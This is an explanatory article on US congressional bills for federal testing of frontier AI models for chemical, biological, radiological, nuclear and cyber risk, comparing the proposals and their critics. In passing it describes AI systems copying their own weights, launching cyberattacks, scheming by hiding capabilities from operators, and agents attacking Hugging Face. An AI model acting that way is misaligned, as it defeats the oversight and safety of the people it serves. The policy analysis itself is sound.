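# Bills in the US Congress for federal testing of frontier AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

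## Why senators proposed federal testing, and their 2024 framework

Since April 2024, US senators have proposed several times that the federal government test the most capable AI models, or review tests of them, before release. Their main fear is that such a model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a company to check, before releasing a model, whether it gives useful advice on a nerve agent or a pathogen. The proposals would change that for the largest models.

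The existing checks are voluntary. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed safety commitments at the White House, an outcome that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described as sticking with self-regulation. The six have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In August the administration also completed a voluntary testing framework that covers models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Five weeks later the White House had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains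 hidden*. Officials may have more say in practice than any statute gives them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote that one new licensing bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Without a statute, an administration can drop such a practice at any time.

A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, and a sponsor who still wants to pursue it must reintroduce it in the next Congress. The last Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and the present one ends on 3 January 2027.

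### What a test for weapons risk measures

CBRN risk is the risk that someone uses chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials to cause mass harm. A radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Several of the Senate proposals also cover cyberattacks. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or help a user do, and of how well its safeguards hold. For weapons risk, experts typically identify the most dangerous steps toward a weapon, and testers check whether the model can perform them or guide a non-expert through them. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get the model to provide help it should refuse.

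Baseline risk is what a person could do without the model, using search engines, textbooks and colleagues. Tests are useful if they measure how much the model adds to that, which specialists call uplift. A model that only repeats a library book adds close to nothing. In a letter to colleagues, included in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024) from Senator Angus King's office, the senators behind the framework conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the information online, especially with some expertise. They worried that a single tool would gather it all and let a non-expert get at it with simple questions.

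By 2026 at least one developer thought its models had gone well past that baseline. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August 2026, said that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". A month later, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's published report on testing a model), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes similar results for the next version in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the work expert teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. However, no team's report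 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how new its ideas were.

All of that comes from the company that sells the model. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's second, expert-level threshold for these weapons, but doubted that the method would give warning before a later model crossed it. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged the company to develop new tests with third parties and conduct independent risk assessments. Supporters of federal testing want the government to be one of those third parties.

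### Who can test models now

The federal government already tests frontier models when developers consent. The testing is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can measure the models' underlying capabilities. Staff from other agencies can take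 part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

CAISI has no power to compel developers, so one that signs no agreement does not have to give it access. NIST describes the agreements as a way of "driving voluntary product improvements", and the company therefore still decides whether to release a model.

The Energy Department is the other natural choice to test models, especially for nuclear risk. Its National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the country's warheads, and the department's national laboratories employ weapons scientists and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Testers need to know the correct answer to judge what a model says about a bomb, and most Americans who know it hold security clearances and work for the department or its contractors. In 2024, Anthropic gave the nuclear agency access to Claude for such tests, which again required the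 developer's consent.

### The case the senators made

Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) published their framework on 16 April 2024. They sent a letter about it to the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI, including Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader.

The senators based their case on testimony and forecasts. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory told a Senate committee in September 2023 that a small group working in secret with sufficiently powerful AI could develop a novel chemical, biological or cyber threat. At another hearing that month, a subcommittee heard that the government might lack the authority to respond to such risks from general-purpose models. The senators also cited a red-teaming study in which a language model produced instructions for a dirty bomb. The study's author acknowledged that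 the model's first answers contained information widely available online, but gave more weight to the precise estimates it produced under further questioning. This was weak evidence of a present danger, and the senators did not present it as such. Senator Angus King's office said the framework applied only to models "still yet to be developed".

The senators had an existing federal rule to start from, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It also directed the Energy Department to develop tools for assessing whether a model's outputs could lead to CBRN threats. The senators wanted Congress to consider something permanent. A president can revoke an executive order but not a statute, and President Trump revoked this order on 20 January 2025, his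 first day back in office.

The 10^26 figure refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would take about 116 days to perform that many. Compute is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

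### How the framework would have worked

The senators' text, which the policy archive AGORA preserves as AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), runs to about two pages. (The archive labels it as enacted, which is a mistake. It was a proposal, and not yet even a bill.)

The framework would have covered only models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. This would have excluded an enormous weather model, as well as a specialised biology model trained with less computing. The biology exclusion is more troubling, because a small model with the right training data might contain more information about pathogens than a far larger chatbot. The senators did want regular reviews of the 10^26 threshold.

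The framework's first duties would fall on companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing power for AI. They would have to report large purchases or heavy use to a federal overseer, and know and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. The senators suggested using the executive order's threshold for what counts as large, which for a computing cluster was a capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

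Under the framework, a developer would notify the overseer before starting a training run for a covered model. The developer would have to build in safeguards against the four risks the senators had chosen (biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear) and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or early leaks of the model. The overseer might also require reports on the safeguards and cybersecurity.

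Before release, the model would undergo an evaluation, and the developer would need a licence from the overseer. The licence would come in tiers. For a low-risk model, it could permit open release, where the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and anyone can run or alter the model. A riskier model might get a licence for limited public use, or for vetted customers only. The tiers matter because a developer can cut off a customer's access but cannot recall weights once people have copied them.

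AGORA's text limits the evaluation to whether the model has "sufficient safeguards" against the four risks, so an overseer could not have refused a licence over bias, fraud, disinformation or lost jobs. The senators mentioned those problems in their letter but left them to other legislation. The list of risks does not name radiological weapons, which is odd because the senators mentioned a dirty bomb in the letter, though "nuclear" could be read broadly to include them.

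The senators left much of the detail for later drafting. They proposed no penalties and no deadline for a licensing decision, and they did not explain how an evaluator would tell a low-risk model from a high-risk one. They also did not decide whether federal staff would run the tests or check the developer's results.

### Four candidates for overseer

The senators also left open who would hold these powers, and offered Congress four possibilities.

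One option was a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments jointly review foreign investments in American businesses for threats to national security. Each department could bring its own specialists, and a single body would coordinate them. This suited the list of risks fairly well, because biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear expertise sits in different parts of the government.

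The senators gave little argument for the Commerce Department beyond noting that it could draw on NIST, which writes technical standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. They gave more reasons in favor of the Energy Department, citing its expertise in high-performance computing, its oversight of the national laboratories, and its long experience with restricted data, classified information and national security.

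The last option was an agency created for the purpose, on the grounds that frontier models, the most capable of their time, pose new risks that do not fit neatly within any existing agency's jurisdiction.

Whichever overseer Congress chose would have a staff of AI scientists and engineers alongside weapons and security specialists, whom other agencies could lend, and would report to Congress on unforeseen risks. The choice of overseer was one of the main differences between the bills that followed. The December 2024 bill gave the role to the Department of Commerce, and the 2025 bill gave it to the Department of Energy.

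### The responses

In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Senator Jack Reed's office invited the public and interested organisations to respond to the framework by 17 May 2024. To try to address one likely complaint in advance, the senators had written in their letter that new requirements must not bar new entrants or cause American companies to lose their lead over foreign adversaries.

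The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, replied on the last day. MIRI welcomed the framework in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). But the senators had considered only misuse, where a person with bad intentions gets help from a model. MIRI wanted the evaluations to also cover model autonomy, the chance that a capable system does serious harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. For instance, a system might launch a cyberattack to gain resources or copy its own weights to another computer.

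If MIRI was right about that, the licence came too late because it applied only at release. A check before release can work against misuse, since a terrorist needs access to the model, but a model that acts on its own can do damage during training or internal testing. MIRI therefore asked for evaluations throughout development. Its argument looks stronger now than it did in 2024. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

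MIRI's other main objection was to a fixed compute threshold. It cited an estimate that, as training methods improve, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in April 2024 would take about 6 × 10^24 by December 2026, a sixteenth as much, and would fall below the threshold. MIRI wanted the regulator to have the power to change the threshold quickly, and hoped that thresholds based on capability would eventually replace it.

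MIRI also warned against trusting safeguards that developers add by fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who holds the weights can undo that training quickly and cheaply. It concluded that evaluators should assume a model intended for open release has no safeguards. On that view, evaluators should not judge an open model by whether it has "sufficient safeguards", and the top licence tier should go only to models that would be harmless without any.

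Finally, MIRI asked that the senators' framework include external audits by the overseer or another suitable body, arguing that AI companies should not be "grading their own homework".

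## The 2024 bill for a Commerce Department review before release

The four senators turned their framework into a bill eight months after publishing it. With Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, they introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S. 5616) on 19 December, fifteen days before that Congress ended. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with national security experience. Eight agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each have lent the office at least one employee for at least a year. The senators had chosen Commerce from their list of possible overseers, but this staffing arrangement kept part of the interagency option.

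### What the bill covered

The bill kept the framework's threshold of 10^26 operations and its coverage of both general-purpose and specialised models. It added radioactive materials to the list of specialities, which fixed the omission of radiological weapons. A covered model also had to be "accessible to users in the United States". This looks like a drafting error, because a model awaiting its first release has no outside users. Presumably the sponsors meant models that Americans could use once released.

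Deployment meant releasing a model, selling it or otherwise giving anyone outside the developer access to it, including by publishing the weights. A company could use a covered model internally for any length of time without running the government's test. During development, though, it had to follow the office's red-teaming standards, protect the weights under federal cybersecurity standards, and report on both.

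The bill would have required the owner of any data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and ownership. At full use, such a site could reach 10^26 operations in 11.6 days. Real training runs achieve well under the theoretical maximum, and at 40 per cent the same run would take 29 days. Cloud companies and sellers of export-controlled chips would also have had to check the identity of foreign customers. But the senators dropped the framework's requirement that developers notify the overseer before a training run, so the office might have known about a large data centre without knowing what anyone was training there.

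### The test and the review

The bill gave the office one year from enactment to design an evaluation, write a standard rubric for grading the results and issue regulations. The Commerce Secretary could take 180 days of that year to set up the office, which might have left the staff about six months for this work.

The bill required the evaluation to measure whether a model could produce outputs that raised CBRN or cyber risk above a baseline. It defined baseline risk as a measure of a person's ability to create such a threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". The baseline therefore included any help people could get from smaller models, and would have risen as those models improved, but it excluded help from covered models already on the market. A new model could have scored well above the baseline even if it was no more dangerous than one a rival had released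 a year earlier.

The Under Secretary could not require developers to test for any other risk in the evaluation. Like the framework, the bill therefore left out most of the autonomous misbehaviour that MIRI had asked the senators to include.

The rubric graded safeguards. A model might know a great deal about nerve agents and still pass if it reliably refused to share it.

The developer would run the evaluation itself, then send the Under Secretary a written notice and the results. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan called this a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The Under Secretary could then choose whether to open a review. Reviewers would grade the results against the rubric and could demand further materials. They would have 90 days from the date the Under Secretary accepted the notice, but the bill set no deadline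 for accepting it.

If the review found that the developer had not sufficiently mitigated the CBRN or cyber risks, the Under Secretary could prohibit deployment. The office had five days after the review to tell the developer its decision and had to explain it. The developer could ask for a second review, which the office had to complete within 90 days. The developer could also appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who had another 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

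Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. Breaking any other part of the Act, or a regulation under it, would have carried a fine of up to $1 million a day. A company that skipped the test would therefore have risked a fine but not prison, because the crime applied only to models that had already been prohibited. The bill authorised $50 million for the office, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

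### A model that fails

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold, and wants to sell access to it. For the biological part of the evaluation, suppose the office has chosen ten difficult steps towards a known pathogen and asks people with basic laboratory training to plan them. Without a covered model they manage two. With the company's model, safeguards switched on, they manage five. (The bill left these details to the office, and the numbers here are invented.)

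The company sends in its results. The Under Secretary accepts the notice on day 0 and opens a review. By day 90 the reviewers have found that the model refuses direct questions but answers when a user breaks the request into innocent-looking pieces. The Under Secretary prohibits deployment and tells the company by day 95.

The company spends 30 days improving its filters and asks for a second review on day 125. That review has to end by day 215, and the company has the result by day 220. If the result is another prohibition and the company appeals the same day, the Secretary must decide by day 310, about ten months after the notice. The bill did not make the second review a condition of appeal, so the company could have appealed as soon as it heard of the first prohibition and had an answer by day 185. But the Secretary would then probably have been looking at the weaker filters.

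### A veto instead of a licence

The framework barred a developer from releasing a covered model until the overseer had granted a licence, whereas the bill allowed release unless the Under Secretary prohibited it. The sponsors promised "a presumption of approval" in their summary. That phrase is not in the bill, but the procedure comes close to creating such a presumption, because the office had to open a review and find a problem before it could stop a release.

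The senators also dropped the framework's licence tiers, under which the company in the example might have received a licence to serve only vetted customers. The bill gave the Under Secretary no such middle option, although the technical feedback that came with a prohibition might have led a company towards a narrower release.

The bill also had a serious gap, because no provision expressly forbade a developer from releasing a model during the review. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window for its review, but the 90 days in the bill's text are a deadline for the office. On a plain reading, a company could submit its results one day and publish the model's weights the next. A prohibition three months later would come after people had copied them. The bill did let the Secretary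 issue regulations on the timing of developers' duties, and a sensible Secretary would have used them to require a wait. Even so, that wait is the most important feature of a review before release, and it would have depended on a regulation that a later Secretary could weaken.

### Supporters and critics

Two advocacy groups immediately endorsed the bill. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) said that it offered "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation", and praised both the presumption of approval and the threat of jail. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* announced the support of Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president, Brad Carson, called the bill "a major step forward". MacKenzie also described the bill as a safeguard against both misuse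 and misalignment, which overstates its scope, given the limit on what the evaluation could cover.

Public criticism of S. 5616 itself is hard to find, probably because the bill would expire two weeks after its introduction and had no chance of passing. The objections below come from organisations arguing against licensing or regulation of AI models in general, and they apply to this bill to varying degrees.

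### Delay and new entrants

Opponents of federal AI rules often argue that the technology changes too quickly for such rules. In 2025, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress to repeat the flexible, market-oriented approach it took to the internet in the 1990s. In a 2026 article about the Trump administration's policy, Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, warned against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology".

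The bill's sponsors tried to limit delay. A first review could take at most 90 days after the Under Secretary accepted the notice, and many models might not have been reviewed at all. Still, 90 days is a long time for a company whose rivals release new models every few months. The bill also did not settle whether each updated version of a model needed a new test. If each one did, a developer that updated its model every month could have had several versions under review at once.

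I̶n̶stitutional capacity seems the bigger problem.

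## The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill for testing by the Energy Department

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025, almost nine months after the 2024 bill died. Their bill would require the Energy Department to test the largest models and developers to cooperate. It does not include the power to prohibit a release, which the 2024 bill would have given to the Commerce Department. Its stated purpose is to collect evidence so that Congress can decide later how to oversee AI.

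### What developers would have to do

The bill covers every AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It makes no exception for systems built for harmless purposes, so it would cover an enormous weather model, but it would not cover a small biology model. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This is nearly the opposite of what MIRI asked for in 2024, which was a regulator that could change the threshold quickly.

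A developer would have to take part in the department's testing program and hand over, on request, any material the program needs, which may include the system's code, training data, model weights and design details. Nobody could release a covered model, sell access to it or publish its weights without doing both. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, and a developer that refused a request would owe it even if it never released anything.

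Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the fine as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That seems doubtful at the minimum rate, because a year of noncompliance would cost $365 million and a frontier model can represent billions in investment. However, the bill sets no maximum and does not specify who would set a higher fine.

Parts of the bill are loosely drafted. It counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model as a developer, so a company that retrained someone else's open model could be asked for training data it had never seen. The duties also begin at enactment, while the department has 90 days to set up the program. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend it, but on a strict reading nobody could release a covered model until the program exists, because release requires taking part in it.

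### What the department would test for

The bill does not contain the words "chemical", "biological", "radiological" or "nuclear". The program would collect data on the likelihood of listed "adverse AI incidents", and the one that covers weapons is the risk of "weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government. A test of whether a model gives useful advice on nerve agents fits easily under that item, but the bill does not require the department to run one, and a Secretary with other priorities could neglect it. The wording also fits poorly with a lone poisoner who has a grudge against an employer but not against the government.

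The same list includes threats to critical infrastructure and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. It also includes loss of control and scheming, which means that a system deceives its operators, for instance by hiding what it can do. The 2024 proposals mostly left out such autonomous misbehaviour. The bill's definition of loss of control is rather broad and includes any behaviour contrary to a system's instructions, such as a chatbot answering in English when its operator asked for French.

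The bill does not require testers to use a baseline like the one in the 2024 bill, though a competent tester would use one anyway.

The testing would be more demanding than under the 2024 bill. Red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to defeat a model's safeguards. Their methods would be at least as good as the jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) that the department expects in real use. The testing would be classified. Where feasible, independent outsiders would make their own classified assessments, and some evaluations would be blind, which presumably means that the assessors would not know whose model they were testing. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures, and the department would also recommend ways to contain the risks it found.

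### Taking part and passing

A developer has to take part in the program before it can release a model, but the model does not have to pass any test. Press accounts often missed this. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model would stay off the market until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria. It bans release only by a person who has not met the two duties, neither of which requires a good test result.

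Under the 2024 bill, the hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations failed its review, and the company could have waited ten months for a final answer. Under S. 2938, the company joins the program and hands over what the Secretary requests. The department's red team finds the same weakness in the safeguards, and the department reports it and recommends better filters, but the company can release the model unchanged the next day.

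If a rival used the same amount of computing to train a model that only forecasts the weather, but refused to hand over the weights, it could not release the model. Thirty days of refusal would cost it at least $30 million. The bill would therefore treat the rival more harshly than a company that cooperated but had a dangerous model.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill gives the department no express veto, but Ball has a point, because it does not define taking part and sets no deadline for the tests or limit on requests for material. The Energy Secretary could decide that a developer has not taken part until testing is complete, and then spend a year on the testing. The bill lacks the 2024 bill's deadlines and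 its appeal to the Commerce Secretary. A court might stop an official who abused the process, but a company with a launch date would probably give in first.

### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight of advanced AI. If the program took its full 90 days to open, that would leave about nine months for testing. In the plan, the Secretary would have to analyse the test results and recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The Secretary would also have to outline automatic monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, suggest whether the work needed a new agency or more money, and update the plan at least once a year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

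The most contentious provision concerns artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. If such a system seemed likely to arise, the program would have to develop options for the government, "including potential nationalization". The department would only write a proposal, and nothing in the bill would let it take over a company. Reason's later article *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* wrongly claimed that the bill would let the department nationalise the technology in that case.

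### Why the Energy Department

The bill gives no reason for choosing the Energy Department, which the 2024 framework had listed as a possible overseer. A Senate bill from July 2024, the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), had made the case for the department at length. Its findings cited the department's 17 national laboratories, with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and described the nuclear agency's data on strategic weapons as the best in the world.

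That earlier bill would have set up a program in the department to evaluate and reduce AI risks, in consultation with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others. The program would have had to examine whether AI could help produce CBRN threats, reveal nuclear weapons information or generate information at a given level of classification. The bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years for the department's wider AI work, including this program, and called for at least 500 new researchers. It would have relied on partnerships with AI companies and put no testing duty on them. It lapsed when the last Congress ended. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would impose a testing duty on companies, but it does not name CBRN weapons and authorises no money.

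### What supporters wanted from it

In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, Hawley argued that national security, civil liberties and labour protections must not "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal accused AI companies of rushing unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. The sponsors did not present the bill mainly as a defence against weapons of mass destruction, but a memo they gave to Axios came closer to that concern. According to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), the memo listed weaponization by adversaries and loss of control among the incidents that the program would study.

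Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had backed the 2024 bill, also backed this one. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that if Silicon Valley is right about what it is building, Congress needs to get serious about oversight. *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* (MacKenzie) includes Carson's full statement.

A post on MIRI's governance site, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), also welcomed the bill, particularly its disclosure rule and its attention to superintelligence, including nationalisation. It argued that the plan for permanent oversight should also cover how the United States could be confident that other countries were controlling superintelligence, and that developers should have to disclose information before training begins or before they use a model internally.

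The bill may be stronger on the second point than the post suggested. It defines developers to include someone who takes steps to begin a training run, so the Secretary could arguably request material at that stage. However, the bill does not require developers to announce a run, and the Secretary cannot ask about one the department does not know about.

### The objections

AI companies have said little in public about S. 2938. The detailed criticism comes mostly from free-market writers, and some of it concerns a different bill. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn put the same Energy Department program, with the same 10^26 threshold, into a much larger draft bill, as Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) reported. Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) attacked that version of the program,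 but its arguments apply almost unchanged to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

The foundation worried most about theft of model weights and trade secrets. A model's weights can be the product of billions of dollars of research, yet fit on a thumb drive, and foreign governments want them. The foundation counted 159 successful intrusions into the department's systems between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in the SolarWinds breach of 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons.

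This objection is serious because the program is meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from adversaries. A partial reply is that the Secretary may ask for the weights but does not have to. Developers already give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and much of the testing needs no more than that. The department also has long experience guarding nuclear secrets, and a breach of its business networks is not a breach of its classified systems. But the bill sets no security standard for the weights the department collects, a strange omission since the 2024 bill set one for developers.

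Coyle (2025), who blogs about chemical-plant security, pointed out in *Review* that nothing in the bill stops the department from sharing what companies submit or releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act. That Act already exempts trade secrets and classified records, so public release is less of a risk than it may seem. Sharing within the government is a more serious concern, because a developer might reasonably want to know whether its training data could end up with another agency that is investigating it.

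The foundation called the program an unfunded mandate and doubted the 90-day timetable. It also asked why the department should duplicate CAISI, which already works with frontier developers and the national laboratories. Supporters can answer that CAISI cannot compel anyone and that the department has its own nuclear expertise. Those points support the choice of department but don't address the lack of funding. The laboratories' weapons scientists have other jobs, and the department would have to pay for testing from its existing budget. It could end up collecting model weights but producing superficial reports.

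Reason magazine objected to the bill's attention to jobs, arguing that fears of imminent replacement by AI are overblown. Effects on jobs are also harder to test for, because they depend on what thousands of employers do with a model after release, whereas a red team can check in a few weeks whether a model helps with a pathogen. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, similarly called pre-release testing in general important but "not enough", and wanted companies to report harmful incidents as well.

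As the sponsors could reply, the bill's breadth burdens developers little, since the department cannot refuse a model over its effect on jobs. But it would strain the testing program, because economists and weapons scientists would compete for the same unfunded budget and the bill does not rank the risks.

Blumenthal promised that the program would give the public the information it needs, but the bill does not require any public report. Test reports go to developers, and the plan for oversight goes to Congress. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a nuclear design would be dangerous. But classification can hide a weak test or a bad result for a favoured company. It could also keep a report from the developer's own engineers if they lacked security clearances. Requiring the department to publish an unclassified summary of each test would fix much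 of this problem.

Coyle acknowledged that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers, but called the duty to provide information, with its penalty, "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into an active one. The foundation argued that the creation of CAISI had already settled the question in favour of voluntary testing, and that Congress should not reopen it. It agreed that the government needs to be able to evaluate frontier models.

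The critics are right that the bill is regulation in the plain sense of the word, since it bans companies from releasing a product without handing over information and sets fines of $1 million a day. Congress would have to pass another law to turn the department's recommendations into licences, but that would be no surprise, because the bill orders the department to recommend licensing requirements. In its post, MIRI expected much the same thing as Coyle and welcomed it, praising the precedent for "imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary".

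### The request for a vote

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reported that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted a "light" touch on AI and had just introduced a bill to let companies seek waivers from federal rules. In June 2026, Legisletter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938* still listed the referral as the latest action.

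In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal tried to get around the delay with a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote. The main arguments for the bill a year earlier had been about jobs and civil liberties, but the sponsors were now arguing from a cyberattack by AI agents. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and Hawley had opened an investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. In the letter, the senators cited "rogue AI agent swarms" and insisted that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

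Hawley also made a more modest argument for the bill. "I think the administration is doing some of this informally", he told reporters, adding that this was good. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted him as saying the bill would put "a little more process around it". That understates the bill, which would make testing compulsory and let the government demand a company's model weights. But it may have been the best argument available to a Republican whose president opposed new AI rules.

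Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, did not get a vote before the midterm elections. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, thought no AI measure was ready for one. Senators of both parties expected none of the pending AI bills to move, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". By the end of September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the elections concerned electricity costs, News From The States reported in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). S. 2938 will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

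## The competing proposals of 2026 and the dispute over compulsory testing

While S. 2938 remained in committee in 2026, other members of Congress worked on proposals that mostly left out the Energy Department and relied on the Commerce Department, where CAISI already tests models by agreement with developers. The proposals differed on who should test for CBRN risk and whether a developer could refuse testing.

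### Giving CAISI a statute

The Commerce Department set up CAISI, and a future Secretary could close it. In June Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) to establish the centre in law, and the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none. The bill would authorise $20 million a year through fiscal 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

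Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient". According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The 2024 bill would have authorised $50 million for an office that mostly graded tests developers had run themselves, so $20 million looks low for a centre that runs its own tests.

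Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, has a similar bill, S. 3952, co-sponsored by Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee. The bill would direct the centre to develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Roll Call's accounts of the two bills mention no requirement to submit a model for testing and no penalty for a bad result, so testing for weapons risk would presumably stay voluntary. The bills would provide a steadier budget and a centre that an administration could not abolish on its own.

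### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much larger proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they published as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a separate bill on the most advanced models.

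The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it excludes weather models, however large, and small biology models. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold but not lower it. If MIRI is right that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, the threshold would need to fall too.

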